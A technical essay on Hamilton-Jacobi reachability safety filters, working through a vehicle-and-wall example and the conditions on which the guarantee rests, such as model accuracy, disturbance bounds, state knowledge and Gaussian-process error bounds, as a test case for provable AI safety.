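# Conditional Guarantees of Reachability Safety Filters as a Test Case for Provable AI Safety

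## What a reachability safety filter does and what it promises

A safety filter checks each action that a controller proposes for a machine, and either lets it through or substitutes one that keeps the machine safe. The controller, called the nominal controller, can be a person, a few lines of code or a neural network whose workings nobody can explain. Such filters are already in service. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the nominal controller, an F-16 student pilot, passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the filter, an automatic ground-collision system, took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

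Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is one way to decide when a filter must step in. It works backwards from the failures to compute every state from which a failure could become unavoidable, and the filter keeps the machine out of those states. The method comes with a theorem, and both the theorem and its conditions are easiest to see on a machine whose state is described by only two numbers.

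### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle drives straight at a wall. Its state, meaning the list of quantities that, with the inputs, determines how it evolves, has two entries: the gap p to the wall, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second. The control u is braking, up to 4 m/s², and negative values of u stand for throttle. There is also a disturbance d, which covers everything that affects the vehicle but is neither controlled nor described by the equations: a slope, a gust, a slick patch of road. It can take any value from −1 to 1 m/s², and positive values push towards the wall. That range is the disturbance bound. The dynamics model, the equation for how the state changes, is then

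dp/dt = −v,  dv/dt = −u + d.

Hobbs and colleagues use the same car and wall as their textbook case, with no disturbance and a maximum braking of 1.

Suppose the vehicle brakes as hard as it can while the disturbance pushes as hard as it can. The net deceleration is 4 − 1 = 3 m/s². The vehicle stops after v/3 seconds and covers v²/(2 × 3) = v²/6 metres on the way, so the gap at its smallest is p − v²/6. Gentler braking would only lengthen the stop, and a weaker push would only shorten it. This number is therefore the worst margin to failure over the future when the control acts best and the disturbance acts worst, which is the definition of the value function:

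V(p, v) = p − v²/6, for v of zero or more.

If the vehicle is backing away from the wall, the gap is at its smallest right now, and V is just p.

At 3 m/s the term v²/6 is 1.5, so V reaches zero at a gap of 1.5 m, where the filter must apply full braking. At 6 m/s it must do so at 6 m. For a vehicle 1.4 m from the wall and still moving at 3 m/s, V is −0.1. If the disturbance pushes at full strength all the way, the vehicle reaches the wall at nearly 0.8 m/s even under full braking. With no disturbance, full braking would stop it in 1.125 m. A negative V therefore means that the brakes alone can no longer guarantee that the vehicle avoids a crash, though it may still stop in time.

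### The general form

The same construction works for any system with a state x, a control u from a set U of available actions, a disturbance d from a bound D, and a dynamics model dx/dt = f(x, u, d). The designer chooses a failure set of states that the system must never reach and a function l(x) that measures the current margin to that set. The function is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it, and is usually the signed distance to the set. For the vehicle, l is the gap p and the failure set is every state with p below zero, so stopping exactly at the wall counts as safe.

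V(x) is then the smallest value that l takes along the system's whole future path when the control is chosen to make that value as large as possible and the disturbance to make it as small as possible. This is a two-player game, and its theory goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) recounts that Isaacs distinguished games of kind, which a player wins or loses, from games of degree, in which the players compete over a quantity, and showed how to turn the first into the second. For example, a game over whether a vehicle hits a wall can be turned into a game over how close it gets, and whoever plays the second optimally also plays the first optimally. This helps in practice because an algorithm can follow the slope of a quantity, while a yes-or-no outcome has no slope to follow.

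The rules let the disturbance react to the current control, but not to future ones. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that this gives the disturbance no advantage when the two inputs act on the system separately, as they do in −u + d.

To compute V for a period that ends at time T, one solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

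min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max min ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The max runs over controls in U and the min over disturbances in D. The condition at time T holds because no time is left, so the worst future margin is the present one. The first term in the braces, l − V, is never negative because V is the worst margin from now on, which includes the present margin. In the second term, the gradient ∇V gives the change in V per unit of each state variable, and f gives the rate at which each variable changes. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, under the best control against the worst disturbance. Adding ∂V/∂t accounts for the decrease in remaining time.

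Because the outer min equals zero, neither term is negative and at least one is zero. If the worst moment is the present one, V equals l. If it still lies ahead, V is the value l will have at that moment under optimal play, and V stays constant as that play unfolds.

For many systems, V stops depending on T once T is long enough. At 3 m/s, for example, the vehicle can be made to lose at most 1.125 m of gap in half a second and 1.5 m in a full second. The maximum over ten seconds is still 1.5 m, because the vehicle has stopped by then. Once V no longer changes with T, the term ∂V/∂t drops out and V depends only on the state.

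The safe set is the set of states where this settled V is zero or more. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that, for specified dynamics, actuation limits and disturbance assumptions, the sign of V classifies every state. This safe set is also the largest one, which matters because small safe sets are easy to find. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot is perfectly safe from collisions in a static room if it never moves, though such a robot may be of little use. In bigger systems the largest safe set behaves much as v²/6 does. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute it for a race car modeled with five state variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate), and the safe region shrinks away from the track's edges as speed increases.

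The filter itself is one line of logic:

- if V(x) is above zero, apply whatever the nominal controller proposes;
- otherwise, apply the control that achieves the max in the inequality, the one that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance.

For the vehicle, the second line always gives u = 4. Engineers call this a least-restrictive filter because it overrides the nominal controller only at the edge.

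Papers use different sign conventions for V. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, measure violation instead of margin. Their V is positive where the disturbance can force a failure and zero everywhere in the safe set, and the max and min are swapped. Reversing the sign puts their equations in the form above.

### Checking the example against the inequality

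The gradient of V = p − v²/6 has the entries 1 and −v/3. Multiplying by the dynamics gives the rate of change of V:

−v + (v/3)(u − d).

The best control is u = 4 and the worst disturbance is d = 1, which makes this −v + v = 0. The other term, l − V, is v²/6, which is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero, as the inequality requires. For a vehicle backing away, V = p, so l − V is zero. The rate of change is −v, which is positive because v is negative, so the smaller term is again zero and the inequality holds.

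A function can pass this check without being the value function. For example, the constant V = −1 satisfies the settled inequality at every state short of the wall, because its gradient is zero and l − V is positive, but it would classify all of those states as unsafe. The condition V(x, T) = l(x) excludes such solutions, which is why solvers start from the margin function and work backwards in time until V stops changing.

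The example is also simpler than most because its V has a gradient everywhere. Value functions in general have kinks, for instance where swerving left and swerving right around an obstacle are equally good. Mathematicians handle the kinks with a generalised kind of solution, called a viscosity solution, which needn't have a gradient at every point. Wang and colleagues add that the V for an unlimited future may not even be continuous.

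### Why the nominal controller can be anything

The state moves continuously, so a positive V must reach zero before it can become negative. At zero the filter brakes at u = 4, and V changes at the rate −v + (v/3)(4 − d) = v(1 − d)/3, which is zero or more as long as d is at most 1. V therefore cannot fall below zero, and the vehicle cannot reach the wall.

That argument does not depend on the nominal controller, which could be a well-tuned cruise control, an untrained neural network that emits random numbers, or a program written to hit the wall. Fisac and colleagues tested their version on a small quadrotor that was learning to fly, and let the learning algorithm rewrite the controller during operation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that the verification need not be repeated when the controller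 changes. Hsu and colleagues state as a proposition that, with a perfect filter in place, a designer can optimise for the task without considering safety and still reach the best performance that safety allows.

This is why V counts as a certificate, meaning an object whose checked properties imply safety in the model. We can check V one state at a time, by testing whether some control there keeps V from falling whatever the disturbance does. This avoids following every possible future of the system, which checking safety directly would require.

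The guarantee covers only avoiding the failure set. If a vehicle's controller always heads for the wall, the filter will stop the vehicle in front of it, but the vehicle will do no useful work. Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller.

The filter can also switch rapidly between braking and handing back control, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the controller keeps driving towards the wall and the disturbance happens to be zero. Full braking raises V above zero, the filter hands control back, and the cycle repeats. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) smooth this out with a rule that acts earlier. It requires the rate of change of V to be at least −γV, where γ is a positive number that the designer picks. Among the controls that meet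 this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the nominal control. For the vehicle, the rule requires braking of at least 4 − 3γV/v. With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 3 m/s, the filter forbids throttle from a gap of 5.5 m, requires braking of at least 3 m/s² at 2.5 m, and requires the full 4 m/s² at 1.5 m. In theory any γ of zero or more is safe, but small values make the vehicle overly cautious.

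### The guarantee and its conditions

A reachability safety filter guarantees that the system never enters the failure set, whatever the nominal controller does, if seven conditions hold. The dynamics model must be right, and the disturbance must stay within its bound. The filter must receive the true state, use the correct V, and act the moment V reaches zero. The system must start in the safe set, and the failure set must contain everything that ought to count as failure.

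Hsu and colleagues contrast the filter's guarantee with probabilistic guarantees, which allow a small chance of catastrophe even when every assumption holds. Under the filter's guarantee, that chance is zero, provided all seven conditions hold in the real system.

1. The model is right. Full braking really does deliver 4 m/s², and the equations leave out nothing that the disturbance bound doesn't cover. When a real system departs significantly from its model, as Hobbs and colleagues put it, guarantees derived from the model are invalid.
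2. The disturbance stays in its bound. The designer has to choose that bound, and Fisac and colleagues describe the bind: a generous one shrinks the safe set and the freedom of the controller, while a tight one may fail to cover what the world actually does.
3. The state is known. The filter computes V from p and v, so it needs the true p and v. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) observes that standard reachability analysis assumes exact knowledge of the state, while real robots act on noisy estimates.
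4. The filter acts in time. The proof has the brakes come on at the instant when V is zero. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, notes that robots update their controls at intervals, and that between two updates a system can jump from a state with positive V to one with negative V.
5. The value function is correct. For the vehicle it is a formula that anyone can check by hand. For most machines it is the output of a numerical solver or a neural network.
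6. The failure set says what is meant. The theorem protects against p below zero and is silent about a pedestrian in front of the wall or a lorry close behind. Even the geometry takes some care. In simulations, Borquez treats a robot as a point and so has to enlarge the failure set by 0.17 m to allow for the robot's body.
7. The start is safe. A vehicle that wakes up 1 m from the wall at 3 m/s has a V of −0.5. With no disturbance it needs 1.125 m to stop, so it will hit the wall unless something such as an uphill slope happens to help the brakes, and the theorem never said otherwise.

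A designer who doubts the model can treat the possible error as part of the disturbance. Brakes that might deliver only 3.5 m/s², for example, can be modeled as brakes that always deliver 4 m/s² with an extra push of up to 0.5 m/s². Taken to the limit, this makes the first condition trivially true. Hsu and colleagues mention a model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state. This model fits every system, but its safe set is empty because the disturbance can cause a failure from any state. A safety guarantee therefore needs some assumption that limits how the system can behave.

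Specialists know all this, and the better papers say what their guarantees leave out. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) states that its formal guarantees do not cover errors in how the control acts on the system, measurement noise, or the effects of updating at intervals, unless these fit the form of uncertainty it assumes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls for fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's computation fails. Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee sets out the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures, so critics misread it when they complain that it chases an impossible "absolute safety". That seems right, so the argument should be about whether those conditions hold.

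Proposals for guaranteed safe AI seek the same kind of promise for far more capable systems, through a proof that relies on a world model, a specification and a verifier. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical dialogue filter that would change an AI's sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The example of the vehicle and the wall is a good test case for such proposals because the theorem already exists, its proof takes a paragraph, and anyone can check each premise against a real machine.

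## The model of the system

The first condition on the guarantee is that the dynamics model is right. For the vehicle and the wall, the model is two short equations, but a designer who uses them also makes several unstated assumptions.

One assumption is that p and v are the whole state. Brake temperature, tyre wear and what the driver did two seconds ago must either have no further effect on the car's motion or have an effect that fits within the disturbance bound.

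Fisac and colleagues also require the dynamics, the rates at which the state changes, to be bounded and Lipschitz. Bounded means that the rates have a limit, so the state can change only so much in a short time. The vehicle meets this condition only if the designer caps its speed, because otherwise dp/dt = −v has no limit. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times that amount. For the vehicle L is 1, because raising v by 1 m/s changes dp/dt by 1 m/s and doesn't change dv/dt. The Lipschitz condition ensures that each starting state has exactly one future for each choice of inputs. The equation dx/dt = √x fails the condition at x = 0, where the square root is infinitely steep, and a system that starts there can stay at zero forever or grow as t²/4.

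Real machines can fail this condition too. A friction brake slows a rolling vehicle with a large force, which jumps to zero the instant the wheels stop. The vehicle's model has no such jump, so u = 4 would push the stopped vehicle backwards. This error is harmless because the gap is already at its smallest when the vehicle stops.

The theory also assumes that the control limits and the failure set stay constant. Full braking of 4 m/s² must be available in every state and at every moment, whether the brakes are hot or cold. The failure set can have almost any shape but can't change over time, so it can represent a wall but not a moving lorry. To handle a lorry, the designer adds its speed to the state and treats its braking as part of the disturbance.

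A model can break these assumptions, or misdescribe the machine, in two ways. A parameter error is a wrong number in equations that have the right form. A structural error is a missing state or coupling, which no choice of numbers can correct.

### Wrong numbers

Suppose the brakes deliver 3.5 m/s² but the filter assumes 4 m/s². At 3 m/s, the filter brakes when the gap is 1.5 m, but stopping under the worst disturbance takes 1.8 m, so the vehicle hits the wall at 1.2 m/s. If the filter instead assumes 3.5 m/s² and the brakes deliver 4 m/s², it brakes 0.3 m earlier than necessary and the vehicle stops before the wall. The pessimistic model is safe in this example, but pessimistic models are not always safe.

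Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, found otherwise. They studied a car near the limit of its tyres' grip. Grip here means the friction coefficient, which is roughly the largest force a tyre can exert along the road divided by the load pressing it down. The model has eight state variables, and failure means the car's centre of gravity leaves the track. Their value function is a neural network that takes the assumed grip as an input, so they could simulate a car with one grip and give the filter another. They ran 30 trials for each of 81 pairs of true and assumed grip between 0.52 and 1.32. The nominal controller was deliberately bad, and without a filter the car left the track every time.

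When the assumed grip was correct, the filter kept the car on the track in all 30 trials at every grip level. Mismatches of up to about 0.10 also caused no violations. With a true grip of 0.92, violations occurred in 40% of trials when the assumed grip was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. At a mismatch of 0.30, the rate was roughly 90% in both directions. The simulated car followed the filter's equations in everything but grip, so the experiment isolates the effect of parameter error.

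If the filter's model assumes more grip than the car has, the filter overestimates the car's safety margin and intervenes too late. If the model assumes less grip, the filter intervenes often enough, but Sahin and colleagues report that its commands suit a low-grip car and can send a car with more grip off the track.

The value function V helps to explain why the track differs from the wall. When the brakes deliver e more than the model assumes, V's rate of change rises by ve/3, which is never negative, so extra braking never hurts. On a track, extra sideways force that pulls the car away from the outer edge pushes it towards the inner one, so neither overestimating nor underestimating the force is always safe. Overestimating grip is still worse than underestimating it. At a true grip of 0.72, assuming 0.92 produced violations in 73% of trials, against 17% for assuming 0.52.

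One repair is to compute V for a range of grips and use the lowest value. Sahin and colleagues did this for grips within 10% of the true value and saw no violations. On tracks the network had not trained on, the car averaged 12.66 m/s instead of 13.07. In theory the repair can still fail, because a positive minimum means only that for every grip in the band some command keeps the car on the track. That command may differ between grips, and the filter has to pick one without knowing the real grip. Another repair is to build a margin into the computation of V. In *ConDR* (2026), such a margin kept collision rates steady until the mismatch was about as large as the margin.

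Sahin and colleagues also put their filter on a full-size electric car and told a professional driver to leave the track. The surface had a grip of 0.92, and the car stayed on the track at assumed grips from 0.80 to 1.00. In simulation, failures began at assumed grips of 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not test on the car. In further sessions with an automated driver, the car's measured acceleration limits differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction. The car still stayed on the track, so a record without failures is weak evidence that the model is right.

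### A missing state

Now suppose that the vehicle's brakes take 0.1 s to respond, and that it has no thrust in the meantime. No value of the braking limit describes this. At 3 m/s, with the disturbance pushing at full strength, the vehicle speeds up to 3.1 m/s during the lag and covers

3 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.305 m.

It then needs 3.1²/6 = 1.602 m to stop. The total is about 1.91 m, where the model without lag gives 1.5 m.

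A filter that ignores the lag commands full braking 1.5 m from the wall. By the time the brakes respond, the gap is 1.195 m. The square of the speed at the wall is 3.1² − 2 × 3 × 1.195 = 2.44, so the vehicle hits it at about 1.56 m/s. Halving the lag only reduces the impact speed to 1.1 m/s.

Testing could easily miss this. At 3 m/s with no disturbance, the vehicle covers 0.3 m during the lag and 1.125 m while braking, and stops 7.5 cm short of the wall. An engineer who tried the filter at that speed on level ground would see it work, because the room it keeps for the disturbance happens to cover the lag. Below 2.4 m/s, the vehicle hits the wall even with no disturbance, because braking distance, and with it the room kept for the disturbance, shrinks with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during the lag shrinks only in proportion to the speed.

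If the designer knows the lag, the filter can predict where the vehicle will be when the brakes respond and evaluate V there. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses this approach. Its guarantee requires stricter conditions on the starting state than the version without delay, because the filter cannot affect the vehicle until the delay has passed. If prediction errors are large, it guarantees only that the vehicle stays near the safe set. The other option is to include the actuator in the state. In the car model of Sahin and colleagues, the controls are the rates at which steering angle and drive force change, so the angle and the force are two of the eight state variables.

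### When a disturbance can stand in for missing structure

Weak brakes can be modeled as extra disturbance. The same method works for effects the model leaves out if they enter the equations where the disturbance does, stay within a fixed bound, and leave the control strong enough to keep the system safe.

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a partly successful use of a safety filter on a heavy truck that had to keep its distance behind a braking vehicle. The filter's model assumed that the truck's acceleration always matched the command. On the road, the filter failed consistently because the truck responded late. The researchers measured the gap between commanded and actual acceleration instead of modeling the engine and brakes. The gap peaked at around 4 m/s², and they designed for a disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s².

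With well-chosen settings, the truck then kept the required distance, with a margin of 0.35 m at the closest point. In steady driving it followed 4.7 m further back than the intended 25 m. The theorem guaranteed only that the truck would never be more than 4.38 m short of the required distance. The required distance is 2 m when both vehicles stand still, so the theorem alone doesn't exclude a collision. With another setting the truck drove almost the same way, but the theorem guaranteed only that the shortfall would be at most 202.5 m.

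Treating the lag as a disturbance fails for the vehicle and the wall. During the lag the braking falls short by 4 m/s², so the disturbance bound would have to allow a push of 5 m/s² against brakes of 4 m/s². The disturbance could then push the vehicle into the wall from any state, so the safe set is empty, although 0.41 m of extra gap would have covered the lag at 3 m/s. The bound limits the size of the error at each instant but doesn't account for the error lasting only a tenth of a second.

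In *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021) study errors that, unlike outside disturbances, depend on the filter's own past commands. For example, if commands take effect τ seconds late, the error at time t is w(t) = u(t − τ) − u(t). They assume no limit on the error's size at any given moment. In their simulation, a delay of 0.13 s makes a point mass clip an obstacle that it otherwise avoids, and the filter's commands start to oscillate.

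Their remedy limits a running total instead. In its simplest form, for every time T,

∫₀ᵀ w² dt ≤ ∫₀ᵀ u² dt,

so the error can never have carried more energy than the commands. For delays they let the allowance vary with the frequency of the commands, and they give later moments more weight. The filter keeps this account as it runs, which means that it remembers something about its past commands. One such limit can cover every delay up to a chosen maximum, but the designer still has to get the maximum right.

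A constant error bound works poorly when the error grows with the state. If brakes lose 0.1 m/s² for every metre per second of speed, no constant bound covers all speeds. A bound that covers speeds up to 20 m/s must be 2 m/s² larger, which leaves 1 m/s² of net braking and raises the required gap at 3 m/s to 4.5 m, when 1.61 m would be enough. Fisac and colleagues let the bound vary with the state, which solves the problem if the designer knows how the error grows. It doesn't help with effects that nobody has encountered yet, such as the fan they later switched on beside their quadrotor.

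A model error of constant size can affect safety more in some states than in others. *FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026) examines filters that treat a quadrotor as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, although a real quadrotor has to tilt first. These filters rely on a safety function, similar to V, staying above zero. The function's true rate of change differs from the predicted rate by the acceleration error times the function's gradient with respect to velocity. For the function used in the paper, that gradient is proportional to speed, so the same error has twice the effect at twice the speed. *FastBridge* therefore puts the full quadrotor dynamics into the filter. It also adds a backup manoeuvre, which the filter simulates ahead of time, for when the main calculation has no solution within the rotors' limits.

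The direction of the model error also matters. If the wall moves towards the vehicle at 0.2 m/s, the error is in dp/dt, but d appears only in dv/dt, so d cannot represent it. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* assumes a form of uncertainty with the same limit, which covers model error only in directions that the designer has specified beforehand.

### Bounding the error between two models

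Engineers often plan routes with a model they know is too simple, because planning with a detailed one takes too long. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert et al., 2021) quantifies the resulting structural error. It uses a simple planning model to choose the path and a detailed tracking model, with more state variables and a disturbance, to represent the machine that follows it.

If the plan stops suddenly while the vehicle follows it at 1 m/s, for instance, the vehicle overshoots by up to v²/6 = 0.17 m. FaSTrack finds the worst such error over all possible plans by treating the two models as players in a pursuit game. The state of the game is the tracking model's position relative to the planning model, together with the tracking model's other variables, such as speed. The tracking controller minimizes the distance between the models, while the plan and the disturbance maximize it. The value function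 is the largest distance that ever occurs under optimal play, and Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute it as before, with max and min swapped. Its lowest level defines a region around the plan, called the tracking error bound, that the machine never has to leave. The planner enlarges every obstacle by that bound and otherwise ignores the detailed dynamics. As with the filter, the optimal controller has to take over only at the edge of the bound.

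In simulation, a car with five state variables followed a planning model with three that moved 0.1 length units per second. The bound on the tracking error was 0.065 units, and the actual error stayed below 0.05 because the random disturbances were milder than the worst case. A quadrotor with ten variables followed a point that could change velocity instantly, with an error bound of 0.9 m. For a third pair of models, the solution of the game did not converge, because a quadrotor can't keep up indefinitely with a planning model that is free to accelerate away. Chen and colleagues therefore computed a bound that grows by a known amount over a 15-second horizon.

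The five-variable computation took about 23 hours, and five variables is the stated limit of the method. The quadrotor computation was feasible only because the quadrotor's equations split into pieces with at most four variables each. Designers leave structure out of the model partly because of these computational limits.

Later work replaces the grid with neural networks. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) computes the bound with a neural solver. In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) train a tracking controller and its error bound together. After each round of training, a solver searches for cases where the error could grow when it should shrink, and they add any it finds to the training data. If the solver finds none, the bound holds within the region searched, up to the solver's numerical precision. If training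 reaches its iteration limit first, the algorithm returns its latest controller without that guarantee.

Other work studies when safety in a simple model carries over to the full system. Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, give sufficient conditions and test them on a simulated drone and a real hopping robot. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024) objects that established results of this kind assume a tracking error that shrinks exponentially to zero, "which never holds in practice". de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, weaken the requirement to one that is necessary and sufficient for a bounded safe set to carry over smoothly. If the full system starts near the simple model's safe set, it must stay near that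 set and converge to it, at any speed. They also show that for some mechanical systems no controller can achieve this with a given simple model. Their condition still requires the error to vanish eventually, whereas FaSTrack allows a persistent error and leaves a margin for it.

All of these methods compare one model with another. Chen and colleagues assume "a perfectly representative tracking model", so the designer has to use the disturbance bound to cover the difference between that model and the real machine.

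## The bound on disturbances

The theorem assumes only that the disturbance stays within its bound, which is the set of values it can take in the game that defines V. The disturbance can be constant, random or chosen by someone who wants a crash, and it can jump from one value to another at any moment.

If the bound is D m/s², an approaching vehicle needs a gap of v²/(2(4 − D)) to be sure of stopping. At 3 m/s with D = 1, this is 1.5 m. If the real disturbance is 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 1.8 m, but the filter still waits until the gap is 1.5 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.22 m/s. A designer who assumes 3 m/s² to avoid this has to keep a gap of 4.5 m. The same increase in the bound adds more to the gap as the bound approaches the strength of the brakes. Going from 1 to 1.1 m/s² adds 5 cm, while going from 3 to 3.1 adds 50 cm. At 4 m/s² the brakes can only cancel the push, so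 no approaching vehicle is in the safe set at any distance, and above 4 even a parked vehicle isn't safe.

A bound that is too large makes the vehicle less useful but doesn't make it less safe. A control that keeps V from falling against every push in a large set also does so against every push in a smaller one. (Tyre grip was different, because the car could leave the track whether the filter assumed too much grip or too little.)

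The vehicle can still stop in time when the bound is too small. Under full braking V changes at the rate v(1 − d)/3, so the vehicle avoids a crash if d, averaged over the braking distance, is at most 1. For example, if d is 1.5 m/s² over the first half of that distance and 0.5 m/s² over the second half, the vehicle stops just as it touches the wall. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its premise fails once d exceeds 1.

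### Where the bound comes from

The simplest way to set the bound is by engineering judgement. Fisac and colleagues started two of their quadrotor flights with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² on unexplained vertical acceleration, the same at every height and speed. For a lighter quadrotor, which wind affects more, they used ±2 m/s².

Another source of the bound is system identification, which means fitting the model to measurements and seeing how much they still disagree. To find the quadrotors' thrust, the researchers put each vehicle on a scale, ran the motors and recorded the drop in the scale's reading. The designers of the truck filter also set their bound from measured errors, plus a small margin. Future errors may still be larger than any in the past data.

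To get a bound that varies with the state, Fisac and colleagues learn it from flight data by Gaussian-process regression. This statistical method estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Their model has two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and the vertical speed w changes at the rate

dw/dt = k·u − 9.8 + k₀ + d(x).

Here u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and k and k₀ come from the scale measurements. d(x) stands for everything else, which the researchers treat as an unknown but fixed function of the state x. Failure means hitting the floor or a ceiling at 2.8 m.

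They first compute a residual at each moment by subtracting the acceleration the model predicts for the current command from the measured acceleration. They record this residual as a measurement of d at that state. If the vehicle facing the wall is commanded to brake at 2 m/s² but slows at only 1.4 m/s², the residual is 0.6 m/s².

They then combine the residuals into an estimate for every state, including states the quadrotor has never visited. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the disturbances at two states, which is large when the states are close together. Let X be the list of measured states, d̂ the residuals, K the table of covariances among the measured states, and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. If the starting guess is zero everywhere, the estimate and its variance are

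mean(x) = k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ d̂

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

Suppose the vehicle's disturbance depends only on speed, has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² before any measurements, and varies over a scale of about 1 m/s. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and the only residual is 0.6 m/s², measured at 3 m/s. At that speed, the estimated disturbance is 0.58 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.20. At 5 m/s, the estimate is 0.08 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is almost the same as before the measurement.

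The third step turns these numbers into a bound. At each state, the bound is the interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which contains d with 95% probability. For the vehicle, this interval is 0.19 to 0.96 m/s² at 3 m/s and −1.86 to 2.02 m/s² at 5 m/s. The researchers compute the interval at every point of a grid of states, then solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality with the disturbance restricted to those intervals.

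The variance formula depends on where the measurements were taken, not on the residuals measured there, so a surprising reading shifts the interval without widening it. The interval widens only when the researchers refit the kernel's settings, which they do each time they compute a new bound.

### From one state to all of them

The 95% applies to each state separately, but the theorem needs the bound to hold at every state on a surface. If the disturbances at twenty states were independent, the chance that all twenty lay in their intervals would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Disturbances at neighbouring states are related, so the true chance is higher than under independence, but still below 95%.

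In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated how much wider the intervals must be to hold everywhere at once. They simulated a system with two state variables, drew its dynamics at random from a Gaussian process, and gave their method 100 noise-free measurements. At any single point, a two-component error stays within about 2.15 standard deviations with 90% probability. To get 90% simultaneously for all 15,129 combinations of state and control on their grid, they needed 4.73 standard deviations. A guarantee that also covers the points between grid points required 6.45 standard deviations.

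The wider intervals shrink the computed safe set. The grid guarantee recovered 74.6% of the true safe set and the continuous one 63.0%. The method of *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025), which needs a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics but no dynamics model, recovered 51.3%. Oh and colleagues gave it a constant computed from the true dynamics, which a real designer wouldn't have.

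The 90% is a probability under the assumed Gaussian process, so it depends on the choice of kernel. In a second test, the true dynamics were polynomials rather than samples from the assumed process. The intervals still held for all three kernels tested, but the recovered share of the safe set ranged from 57% to 92%. Neither test included measurement noise.

Engineers often skip this calculation and set the width by rule of thumb. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that this voids the theoretical guarantee of algorithms that tune a system by trying only settings they judge safe, and that it led to safety violations in numerical experiments. Engineers cannot tune the width by trial and error either, because the trials depend on the width for their safety. A follow-up for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), reports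 that a valid width gave uncertainty sets only slightly larger than the common rules did. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) shows that a cruder shortcut, using the estimate alone and ignoring its uncertainty, can label unsafe states as safe even in a two-state system.

Error bounds that hold for all states at once are not new. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) applied one to a simulated robot arm, and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) extends the idea to non-Gaussian noise.

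According to *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), a guarantee for one step from one fixed state doesn't directly extend to several steps along the path a system takes. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) avoids this problem by sampling whole functions from the Gaussian process and simulating the system under each one, so that the resulting set contains the true path with high probability. The method still assumes a known bound on the remaining random noise.

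### One correct level set is enough

Fisac and colleagues proved that the bound only has to hold on one level set of V, the surface of states where V equals some α ≥ 0. If the true disturbance lies within the bound at every state on that surface, and the filter applies its safe control there, the system never leaves the region where V is at least α.

The proof applies the argument that showed the vehicle stays off the wall at V = 0 to the surface V = α. Once V has settled, every state with V ≥ 0 has a control that keeps V from falling against any disturbance in the bound, because otherwise the second term of the inequality would be negative there. The filter can therefore hold the system inside any region V ≥ α, not only the full safe set. The system can leave such a region only by crossing its surface, so the disturbance matters only there.

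Suppose the last half metre before the wall is a steep slope, where the push is 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 1. On the surface V = 0.5, the gap is 0.5 + v²/6, which is at least half a metre, so the bound is correct there and a filter that brakes at V = 0.5 keeps the vehicle off the slope. If the filter brakes only at V = 0, the vehicle can enter the slope at up to 1.73 m/s, and at that entry speed it hits the wall at 1.41 m/s.

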